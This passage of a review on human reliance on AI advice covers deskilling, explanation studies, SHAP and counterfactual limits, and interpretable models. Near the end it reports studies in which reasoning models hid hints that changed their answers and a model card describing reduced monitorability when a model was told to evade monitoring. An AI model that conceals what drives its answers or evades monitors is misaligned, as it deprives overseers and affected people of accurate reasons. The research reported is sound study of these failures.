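The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video during the procedure, and randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months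 after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after it.

Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if this fall was due to lost skill, it happened remarkably fast. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the doctors may instead have been tired or rushed, because the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may also have differed, because the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not.

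The study's figures give some support to these doubts. In the second period, doctors with the AI on found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the 28.4 percent they found before they had any AI. Lost skill could account for that only if it outweighed the AI's help. A heavier workload or a healthier group of patients would lower the detection rate with or without the AI. The study is a good reason to investigate loss of skill, but it doesn't establish how much skill the doctors lost, or whether they would have recovered it after a few weeks without AI.

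The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students to practise maths with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam where AI wasn't available. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints based on teachers' advice instead of full answers, did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI. A trainee loan officer who sees the AI's score before forming his own view may similarly never learn to assess an application himself.

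Experiments that last an afternoon can't detect any of this, and the 2026 review says its averages don't show what happens to skills in the long run. If skills do fade, a person and a system that do well together in the first month may do worse in the third year, because the person becomes less able to spot the system's mistakes. Lange's hope that looking for exceptions would keep professionals in practice has not been tested. A more direct remedy is to have staff judge some cases before they see the system's output. This takes time, but it also lets the institution see whether staff's unaided accuracy is falling.

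### A test for one lender

No average from other people's experiments can tell a lender whether its own officers improve on its own model. It could find out by randomly dividing applications into three groups:

- An officer decides without seeing the score.
- The model decides alone.
- An officer decides after seeing the score.

The officers who see the score, the officers who don't, and the model alone should each approve the same share of similar applicants, say 80 percent. The group with the fewest defaults has then chosen best, even though the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The result is augmentation if the officers who see the score have fewer defaults than those who don't, and synergy if they also have fewer than the model.

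The test has to be large. Suppose 10 percent of the loans that the model approves end in default, and officers who see the score cut this to 8 percent. The lender would need about 3,200 approved loans in each group, or roughly 12,000 applications in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Finding out which officers are worth listening to would be even harder. If an officer approves 400 loans and 10 percent default, chance could easily move his rate by three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average harm the bail judges did by overruling.

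A big lender handles enough applications to run such a test, and could repeat it after a year to see whether the officers' judgement had declined. A small lender might have to pool its results with others. Courts and hospitals would first have to agree on what counts as a good decision, because a judge, for example, may be pursuing a legitimate goal that the test doesn't measure. Virginia had no such agreement about young people, and its judges and its algorithm applied different standards to them.

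## Whether explanations help decision-makers know when to overrule

Most of the bail judges overruled their algorithm in the wrong cases, and explanations are meant to prevent that. If an explanation shows a doctor that a system diagnosed pneumonia because of a mark left by the X-ray machine, she can reject the diagnosis. Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

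### What to measure

A rise in average accuracy doesn't show that people have got better at knowing when to overrule a model. Suppose a model is right on 340 of 400 loan applications, and a loan officer follows 80 percent of its verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. He follows 272 right verdicts and overrules 12 wrong ones, so he makes 284 correct decisions. The lender then adds explanations, and he finds them so convincing that he follows 90 percent of the verdicts, right or wrong. He now follows 306 right verdicts and overrules 6 wrong ones, so he makes 312 correct decisions. His accuracy has risen from 71 to 78 percent, but he catches only 6 of the model's 60 mistakes, down from 12.

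Researchers therefore measure two rates: the share of right verdicts that people follow (*f*) and the share of wrong verdicts that they overrule (*c*). If the system is right in a share *a* of cases and the verdicts are yes/no:

accuracy = *af* + (1 − *a*)*c*

An explanation that only makes the system more persuasive raises *f*, the rate at which people accept right verdicts, and lowers *c*, the rate at which they overrule wrong ones. If both change by the same amount, accuracy still rises whenever the system is right more than half the time. So to show that an explanation helps people recognise mistakes, researchers have to find that it widens the gap between *c* and the rate at which people overrule right verdicts, 1 − *f*. For this officer, the gap is zero both before and after the explanation is added.

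In their 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found greater augmentation in experiments where the AI explained itself (p = 0.002), but this doesn't settle whether explanations help people know when to overrule it. Augmentation would rise even if explanations just got people to follow a good system more often. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature of the experiments separately, made no correction for the number of tests, and treat the result as a hypothesis for future experiments.

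### The same advice with and without an explanation

The early experiments were discouraging. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians AI predictions, some of them from deliberately biased models. The biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which could have revealed the bias. Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

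Language models can explain their verdicts in ordinary sentences, which might work better than highlighted pixels. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was correct for three-quarters of them. Adding written explanations raised the share of correct verdicts that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The share of wrong verdicts they overruled went from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

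Participants therefore made more correct decisions with explanations, but there is no good evidence that they got better at spotting mistakes. They overruled wrong verdicts more often than right ones by about 10 percentage points without explanations and about 12 with them. They would also have done better by never overruling, since the AI was right 75 percent of the time and the groups' accuracy ranged from 62 to 67 percent. Overall, participants overruled 30.5 percent of verdicts, and only about a third of the verdicts they overruled were wrong.

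Mishra and colleagues also showed some people two more verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one based on its specifications. The researchers had arranged the cases so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not these two verdicts agreed. People still treated agreement as a reason to follow the AI, and disagreement did not make them more careful. With the extra verdicts, they overruled 35.8 percent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 41.9 percent without them.

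Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change detectably.

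Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found an exception. They chose logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, so that ChatGPT-5 was right on 60 percent. People who saw only its answers followed 62.5 percent of the right ones and found the correct answer to 27.5 percent of the questions it got wrong. Among people who also read its explanations, these rates rose to 89.2 and 47.5 percent, as both should if explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. This group got 72.5 percent of the questions right, more than the AI did.

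However, each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports the same test statistic for correcting the AI's mistakes and for overall accuracy, so one of them may be an error. The benefit also didn't extend to visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. In that experiment, people given a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2 percent of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

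In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, Cohen and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer first and then its explanation. The 27 participants were right 37.0 percent of the time on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the answer and 48.8 percent after seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

### Experts and lay people

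Explanations might be more useful to people who know enough to judge them. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 people without medical training, who judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Everyone saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's advice.

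| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction and confidence only** | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| **Also a heat map of the important areas** | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| **Also similar images** | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| **Also a written explanation from a language model** | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations look best in the last column because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a worse system, written explanations would still improve average accuracy as long as the system was right more than about 58 percent of the time. A hospital that looked only at the average could therefore adopt the explanations that make patients least able to notice a mistake.

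The same researchers gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong advice barely affected the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu, interviewed by Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, suggests that a doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion.

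This may be right, but the doctors' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5 percent of the time without AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students saw the same kind of cases and tended to follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. But the doctors didn't need the explanations to resist bad advice. They gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written explanations, although that difference could be due to chance.

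Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9 percent with an AI's predictions alone to 82.7 percent when the AI also explained them. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. We can't tell from the average whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes or followed it more often.

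### Visible reasoning

Many chatbots now show some of the reasoning they generate before an answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can include doubts and changes of direction, which might alert a reader to a weak answer. However, it may not reflect what produced the answer.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested the effect of revealing an AI's reasoning on 752 people acting as hiring managers. The AI recommended whether to hire each candidate based on ratings for education and experience. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. This gave participants the kind of evidence that Lange counts as a reason not to defer.

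People who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3 percent of these later cases, compared with 81.7 percent for people who saw long reasoning. Short reasoning had almost the same effect as long reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning and by 15.0 points for people who saw long reasoning. Part of that difference may be because the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half. But the higher agreement in the second half is hard to defend, because participants knew that the AI lacked the most important rating.

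Readers also miss many flaws in the reasoning itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral situation, with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error 69 percent of the time when the researchers had planted a contradiction, 66 percent when the reasoning included an invented detail, and only 39 percent when it left out an important step or fact. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors.

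Omissions matter most for deciding when to overrule a prediction, since Meehl's broken leg is a good reason to reject a prediction because the prediction didn't account for it. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in ordinary, unedited reasoning.

Participants also falsely reported an error in 15.5 percent of the chains that had none. Suppose a loan officer spots flawed reasoning as well as these participants did, and that all 60 of the model's wrong verdicts come with a contradiction while all 340 right ones come with sound reasoning. If he reverses every verdict whose reasoning looks flawed to him, he corrects about 41 mistakes and creates about 53, which leaves him 82 percent accurate, compared with the model's 85 percent. He would do better to check the file when the reasoning looks flawed.

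Lack and colleagues argue that visible reasoning makes a system seem like a mind, and that people are likely to defer to it if they also believe it thinks better than they do. Chen and colleagues found results that fit this theory, but they didn't test whether participants saw the AI as a mind, so participants may simply have found its reasoning persuasive.

Lack and colleagues also argue that an accurate explanation of a wrong answer might not lead people to reject the answer. They cite a study of paediatric care in which some participants noticed that explanations contradicted known medical facts but still trusted the system over their own knowledge, concluding that "the model must know something I don't".

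### Deciding first

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think. These measures reduced how often people accepted wrong advice, but people liked them less.

Xu and colleagues compared the two orders directly. Among lay people, the share who were right only when the AI was right was about 8 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's advice first, though this could be due to chance. Among doctors, the increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 points. After everyone had judged each case both with and without the AI, the order made no detectable difference to accuracy in either group.

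Making a decision before seeing the AI's doesn't fully protect people from deferring to it, because they still have to be able to tell when to keep their own. In Chen and colleagues' study, participants made their own hiring decision first, but they were still more likely to end up agreeing with the AI when they could see its reasoning.

### When an explanation helps

People may not check an AI's explanation if checking it is nearly as much work as doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A simulated AI told people which exit to take. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was much easier to check than the maze was to solve, for example when it marked the route. They also accepted fewer when they could earn more by being right.

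This may be why explanations worked for the LSAT questions. Everything a reader needs is in the question, so she can compare each step of the explanation with the text. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, and checking it may take almost as long as solving the puzzle. A layperson can't check whether a mole's border is irregular enough to suggest cancer, because she doesn't know what a normal border looks like.

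Links to sources can make a chatbot's factual claims easier to check. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), earlier research found that sources helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance. But people have to open the links, and *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that few do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adds that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer only weakly.

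An explanation that is quick to check is useful only if the check can also expose the model's error. Suppose an officer needs 30 minutes to assess a file from scratch, but only two to check the three facts that lowered an applicant's score against the applicant's documents. Over 400 applications, the check takes about 13 hours instead of 200. If 12 of the model's 60 mistakes come from false records among those facts, he can find those 12 in an average of just over an hour each.

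The other 48 mistakes involve correct records, so they would pass the check. If one of them concerns the applicant whose bank's computers failed, an explanation that mentions her missed payments could still help the officer by giving him a reason to look for her bank's letter. An explanation that mentions only her short credit history would give him no such reason, even though it is true and takes seconds to confirm.

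## Whether an explanation can be true to the system and useful for challenging it

A post-hoc explanation can be correct by its method's own definition and still fit several models that would treat the applicant very differently. It may therefore not show which facts affected the score, although an officer who checks those facts and an applicant who complains about them both assume that it does.

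### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two warning flags, a recent missed payment and a card close to its limit. A higher score means more risk, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. All four combinations of flags are equally common. The lender could be using either of these models:

| Applicant's flags | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 1 | 1 |
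| **Exactly one** | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Neither** | 0 | 1 |
| **Average over all applicants** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An applicant with both flags scores 1 under either model, which is 0.75 above the average. SHAP divides that gap between her flags by starting from the average score and adding the flags one at a time, in both orders. Each flag's share is the average change it makes across the two orders.

Under model A, half of the people with a given flag also have the other, so the expected score rises from 0.25 to 0.5 with the first flag and to 1 with both. Each flag's share is the average of the two increases, 0.25 and 0.5, which is 0.375. Under model B, the expected score stays at 0.25 with the first flag, because half of those people score 1 and half score −0.5, and rises to 1 with both. The increases are 0 and 0.75, so each flag's share is again 0.375.

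From these numbers, the applicant would reasonably conclude that each flag counts against her and that she should clear both. If she did, she would score 0 under model A and get the loan, but under model B she would score 1 again and be refused, although clearing only one flag would have got her the loan. No lender would design model B on purpose, but a program that learns from past records can pick up odd combinations, and she can't rule them out from her explanation.

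Many other models would give her the same two numbers. A model does so if it gives a score of 1 to her, *t* to people with exactly one flag and −2*t* to people with neither, whatever the value of *t*. In model A, *t* = 0, and in model B, *t* = −0.5.

The ambiguity grows quickly with more inputs, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) explain in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. SHAP values depend on the model's average scores when different subsets of inputs match the applicant's. A model with *d* inputs has 2^*d* − 1 averages that she doesn't know, and her explanation gives her only *d* equations. She has two equations and three unknowns for two flags, and 20 equations and 1,048,575 unknowns for 20 inputs.

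### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues judge an explanation by how far it narrows down the models that could have produced the decision. Suppose all the applicant knows is that the lender uses some decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of yes/no questions. Her score rules out every tree that would have scored her differently, which leaves a set they call *F*-predict. Her explanation also rules out every tree that would have given her a different explanation, which leaves a smaller set, *F*-explain. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first:

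*R*ₙ(*F*-explain) < *R*ₙ(*F*-predict)

*R*ₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random noise. Take *n* applicants, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the model in the set whose scores best match the labels. The complexity is the average quality of that match over many samples and tosses:

*R*ₙ(*F*) = average of the maximum, over all models *f* in *F*, of [*σ*₁*f*(*x*₁) + … + *σ*ₙ*f*(*x*ₙ)] / *n*

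Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the applicants and *σ*₁ to *σ*ₙ are their labels. If the models that remain after an explanation can match random labels as well as before, the applicant has learned nothing general about how the lender's model treats other people.

This is a stricter standard than faithfulness. A lender that "explains" a score by repeating it is faithful to the model but tells the applicant nothing new. The standard also requires more than ruling out a few models. One common type of explanation, the gradient, gives the rate at which the score changes with each input. A decision tree's score changes only at its cut-offs, so the gradient is zero for almost every applicant. A zero gradient rules out trees with a cut-off exactly at the applicant's values, but the remaining trees could still score applicants in almost any way.

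The proofs cover four popular kinds of explanation, and the pattern is the same for each.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient** | All smooth models | Smooth models whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
| **SHAP** | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| **Rule with some exceptions** | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| **Counterfactual from a local search** | Trees of any depth and all continuous models | Trees of limited depth, and models whose scores change at a limited rate, if the new score is given |

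SHAP fails on deep trees because an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of people who share at least one exact value with her, such as the same income to the cent. A tree without a depth limit can give everyone else in a sample any scores at all without changing her SHAP values. The same is true even of models that add up a separate score for each input, if those scores can jump up and down without limit.

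A lender can restore the missing information in several ways. It can tell applicants that its model is simple, for example that its decision tree uses at most four questions. If it explains decisions with gradients, it can guarantee that the explanations change only gradually among similar applicants, provided the model's slopes are also limited. Or it can give an explanation that holds over a whole region, such as "We refuse everyone who earns under $30,000 and has missed a payment this year." If that rule has no exceptions, it is informative for any model. The true nearest counterfactual is also informative for any model, because it guarantees that no smaller change would have reversed the decision, but the programs lenders can run in practice usually find a nearby counterfactual without proving it is the nearest.

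*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) examines explanations that identify a part of a case that guarantees its result. Sometimes no such part exists, so there is no rule to give. Suppose a lender refuses a man whose file contains two missed payments, and approves a woman whose file contains the same two missed payments and a guarantor. Everything in his file is also in hers, so no part of his file guarantees a refusal. In one set of enzyme data, only 2.2 percent of the cases create this problem, but removing it would require relabelling 82 percent of the set.

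Even without assurances about the model or the explanation's stability, an applicant who learns that $5,000 more income would have got her the loan has learned one true fact about the model, and she can act on it. She can't infer that $6,000 more would also have worked. Günther and colleagues conclude that people can't deduce anything tangible from current methods without such assurances, but this example shows that their conclusion goes too far for counterfactuals.

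Their standard also doesn't measure how much an informative explanation reveals. A model can be "simple" in their sense without being readable. Researchers have built accurate image classifiers that meet similar smoothness conditions, but nobody could follow their calculations by hand.

### Tests that disagree

A lender could test whether its explanations are faithful by changing the inputs they name and checking how the score changes. But Shanklin and colleagues show that a different explanation of the same score can do best on each of three established tests. They construct a four-input model that produces a score of 20, and three explanations that rank the inputs differently. One test measures how well an explanation's numbers predict the fall in the score when each input is removed on its own. Another keeps only the two inputs the explanation ranks highest, to see whether they are enough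 to maintain the score. The third removes those two, to see whether the score falls sharply.

| | Error in predicted falls (lower is better) | Score with only the top two inputs (higher is better) | Score without the top two inputs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation 1** | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| **Explanation 2** | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| **Explanation 3** | 28 | 6 | 1 |

Explanation 1 predicts every fall perfectly, but its top two inputs alone produce a score of only 1. Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single test is the right one. "Faithful" means accurate, and an explanation can be accurate only about a definite claim. A list of reasons could mean that the decision depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it. The lender has to choose a meaning that suits how the reader will use the list.

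They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved profile. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to her history and her card use, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting her card use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If a credit bureau had misreported her card use, she would have no reason from the notice to check it.

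The lender could instead rank each reason by what correcting it alone would achieve. That fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives no weight to either. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement rule, but they think the approved profile should be close to the pass mark, so that applicants learn from the notice where they fell short of qualifying rather than how they differ from an excellent customer.

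### What counterfactuals can expose

A counterfactual explanation is a more definite claim than an attribution, and the EU's highest court has hinted that something like it could be adequate. Huang and Grote ask how well such explanations would help someone contest a decision, depending on what has gone wrong.

In a discrimination case, a counterfactual such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to trigger a review, even if the model treats racial groups equally on average. Other cases need more evidence. If Kyle Behm had learned that a better personality test result would have got him an interview, he would still have needed to show that his bipolar disorder caused the low result, and that it was irrelevant to the job. He had reports from earlier jobs to support him, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not have such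 evidence.

The person also has to receive the right counterfactual. The usual method looks for the smallest change, which suits recourse because a small change may be easier to make. Huang and Grote imagine that Kenji would have been hired if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. The extra year may be the smaller change, but they argue that he should be able to contest the decision using the counterfactual about race, since there is no obvious way to compare a year of work with a different race.

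Ruling out discrimination may require checking many counterfactuals. Suppose a firm would have interviewed a Black woman if she had been a white man, but not if she had been a white woman or a Black man. Checking race and sex separately would find nothing. With *k* yes/no characteristics that the firm may not use, there are 2^*k* − 1 combinations to check, which is 3 for two characteristics, 1,023 for ten and over a billion for 30. A computer can run 1,023 checks quickly, so for a short list, getting the firm to run them and report the results may be harder than the computation. Even a complete set of checks can miss indirect discrimination. If the model uses postcodes that closely track race but has no input for race, changing the applicant's recorded race won't change the output.

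A model can also fail to generalise, applying a pattern that holds for most people to someone it doesn't fit. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron and iron deficiency causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a reason to think the model is wrong about him, provided he knows enough medicine to make the connection. The hospital could choose that counterfactual for him automatically only if it knew where its model goes wrong, in which case it could try to fix the model.

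Counterfactuals are least efficient at revealing errors in data or computation, which is why Huang and Grote would show Aisha her record instead. But the record has to include the figures the bank calculated. If the bank has her income and debts right but uses the wrong formula for the ratio between them, she could confirm every fact she supplied without finding the error.

### Convenient explanations

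A firm could truthfully tell Kenji about the extra year of experience and leave out the rest. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who would require the explanation that best helps him understand why the firm rejected him. Huang and Grote reply that even this explanation may not give him enough to contest the decision. Even if inexperience was the main reason, he has grounds to complain if changing only his race would have got him the job.

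Firms can manipulate other kinds of explanation too. Günther and colleagues cite research in which people developed models together with explanations that always look harmless, and note that auditing explanations afterwards is hard.

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people ask the model their own questions. An applicant who missed two payments because her bank's computers failed could ask whether she would have got the loan without them. If so, she would know that the bank's letter of apology matters. The applicant with two warning flags could find out whether the lender uses model A or model B by asking what would happen if she cleared both. The firm would have to keep the version of the model that made the decision, since a newer version's answers might not apply to that decision.

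Questions would have to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people whose records trained it. People may also waste their questions because they don't know which facts matter. Behm, for example, knew about his disorder but might not have realised that it affected the personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest caseworkers, who could learn from earlier complaints what to ask. They accept that this would be expensive, and that people who are already better off may be quicker to use what they learn to game the model.

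### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using opaque models for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. If it matches in only 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

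Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as debts and missed payments rather than pixels. For example, a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from a person's age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. She argues more generally that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that when they do, some are probably simple. She accepts that finding a good interpretable model can take more skill and computing than training an opaque one, and points out that companies can profit from keeping a model secret.

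The argument gives a lender good reason to try to build an interpretable model before using an opaque one, but Babic and Cohen may be right that the interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate. Suppose again that the lender's scorecard makes 72 mistakes in 400 applications and its opaque model makes 60. If 36 of the scorecard's mistakes are wrongful refusals, and a third of those applicants could spot the problem in the scorecard and get the refusal reversed, the scorecard's total could also fall to 60. This assumes that all 12 complain and that none of the opaque model's mistakes would be corrected.

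An interpretable model shows people the lender's real criteria, but those criteria may still be somewhat arbitrary. If many models are equally accurate, one might refuse an applicant for her short credit history while another approves her. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this the Rashomon problem and argues that it can make even faithful post-hoc explanations arbitrary. The applicant could fairly ask why the lender chose the model that refused her.

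Rudin's solution is also harder to apply to language models. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with her criticism of post-hoc methods but replies that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." He proposes using a language model only to read the documents and write up the result, with a Bayesian network (a diagram of facts and the probabilities that link them) doing the reasoning in between. A person who was refused a benefit could then dispute a particular fact or link. Leonelli considers the conversion of free text into the network's fixed categories an unsolved problem, so the reasoning could be open to inspection but still start from a fact that the language model had misread. A scorecard seems simpler for a lender whose applications are already tables of numbers.

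### Whether a language model's stated reasoning is the real one

Some institutions may be tempted to use a language model's own reasoning, or chain of thought, as the explanation. Researchers often test this reasoning by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

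When researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 percent of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose developers publish their parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. On average, the models acknowledged only 53.9 percent of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with people.

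The same thing could happen with a loan. Suppose a branch manager adds "seems unreliable" to an applicant's file, and a language model that would have approved the loan now recommends refusal. If the model's reasoning mentions only her income, the applicant won't learn from it that the comment changed the recommendation, which is the fact that would best help her contest the decision.

She might not get it even if the reasoning did mention the manager's comment. Young counted keywords and found that about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer may simply leave out most of the reasoning. The figures also depend on how responses are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses produced overall rates up to 12.9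 percentage points apart.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) assesses faithfulness by asking whether the model's reasoning includes everything in the question that affected the answer, whether it is enough to determine the answer, and whether changing it would change the answer. If the answer would stay the same, the reasoning may be rationalising an answer the model worked out directly from the question.

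*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this by removing individual steps from the reasoning of 16 models. Removing a step changed the answers of general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, less than 18 percent of the time. It changed the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini 74 to 88 percent of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24 percent on medical questions. A step that makes no difference may still be true, because a model can reach the same answer in two ways, but a reader can't assume that the decision was based on it.

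The difficulty of the task may explain part of this. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Judging whether a film review is positive, one of the tasks in the step-removal study, takes little reasoning. If a routine loan refusal is equally easy for a language model, its stated reasons may be least reliable for the decisions lenders would most often need to explain.

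Newer models may also be harder to check. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its model card reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well a person or program reading a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. OpenAI says its findings so far come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking its design further, until people could no longer read a model's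 reasoning at all.

An institution can check a model's stated reasons. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors cited as decisive in a model's reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a language model recommended refusing a loan because of two missed payments, the lender could delete the payments from the file and run it again. If the model then recommends approval, the refusal depended on them. If it still recommends refusal, either the stated reason was false or another reason was enough by itself, and the lender should find out which before writing to the applicant.

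## What people with different backgrounds understand and do with an explanation

A true explanation doesn't help an applicant who was refused credit if she misreads it. She may say the lender's letter makes sense, but a better test of her understanding is whether she can predict what the model would do if she paid off her credit card, or spot a mistake in her record. She may also think the refusal fair or unfair, and she may complain, reapply or give up. Studies often measure only one or two of these four outcomes (feeling informed, understanding the explanation, thinking the decision fair and acting on it), and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

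### Feeling informed and being informed

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues showed SHAP explanations of individual decisions to people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants thought they understood the model, but rated their understanding lower after the researchers questioned them about it.

People can also understand a system better without trusting it more. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. People understood it better if they could see its inner workings, or if they could change an applicant's details and see the result. Neither kind of explanation affected their trust in it.

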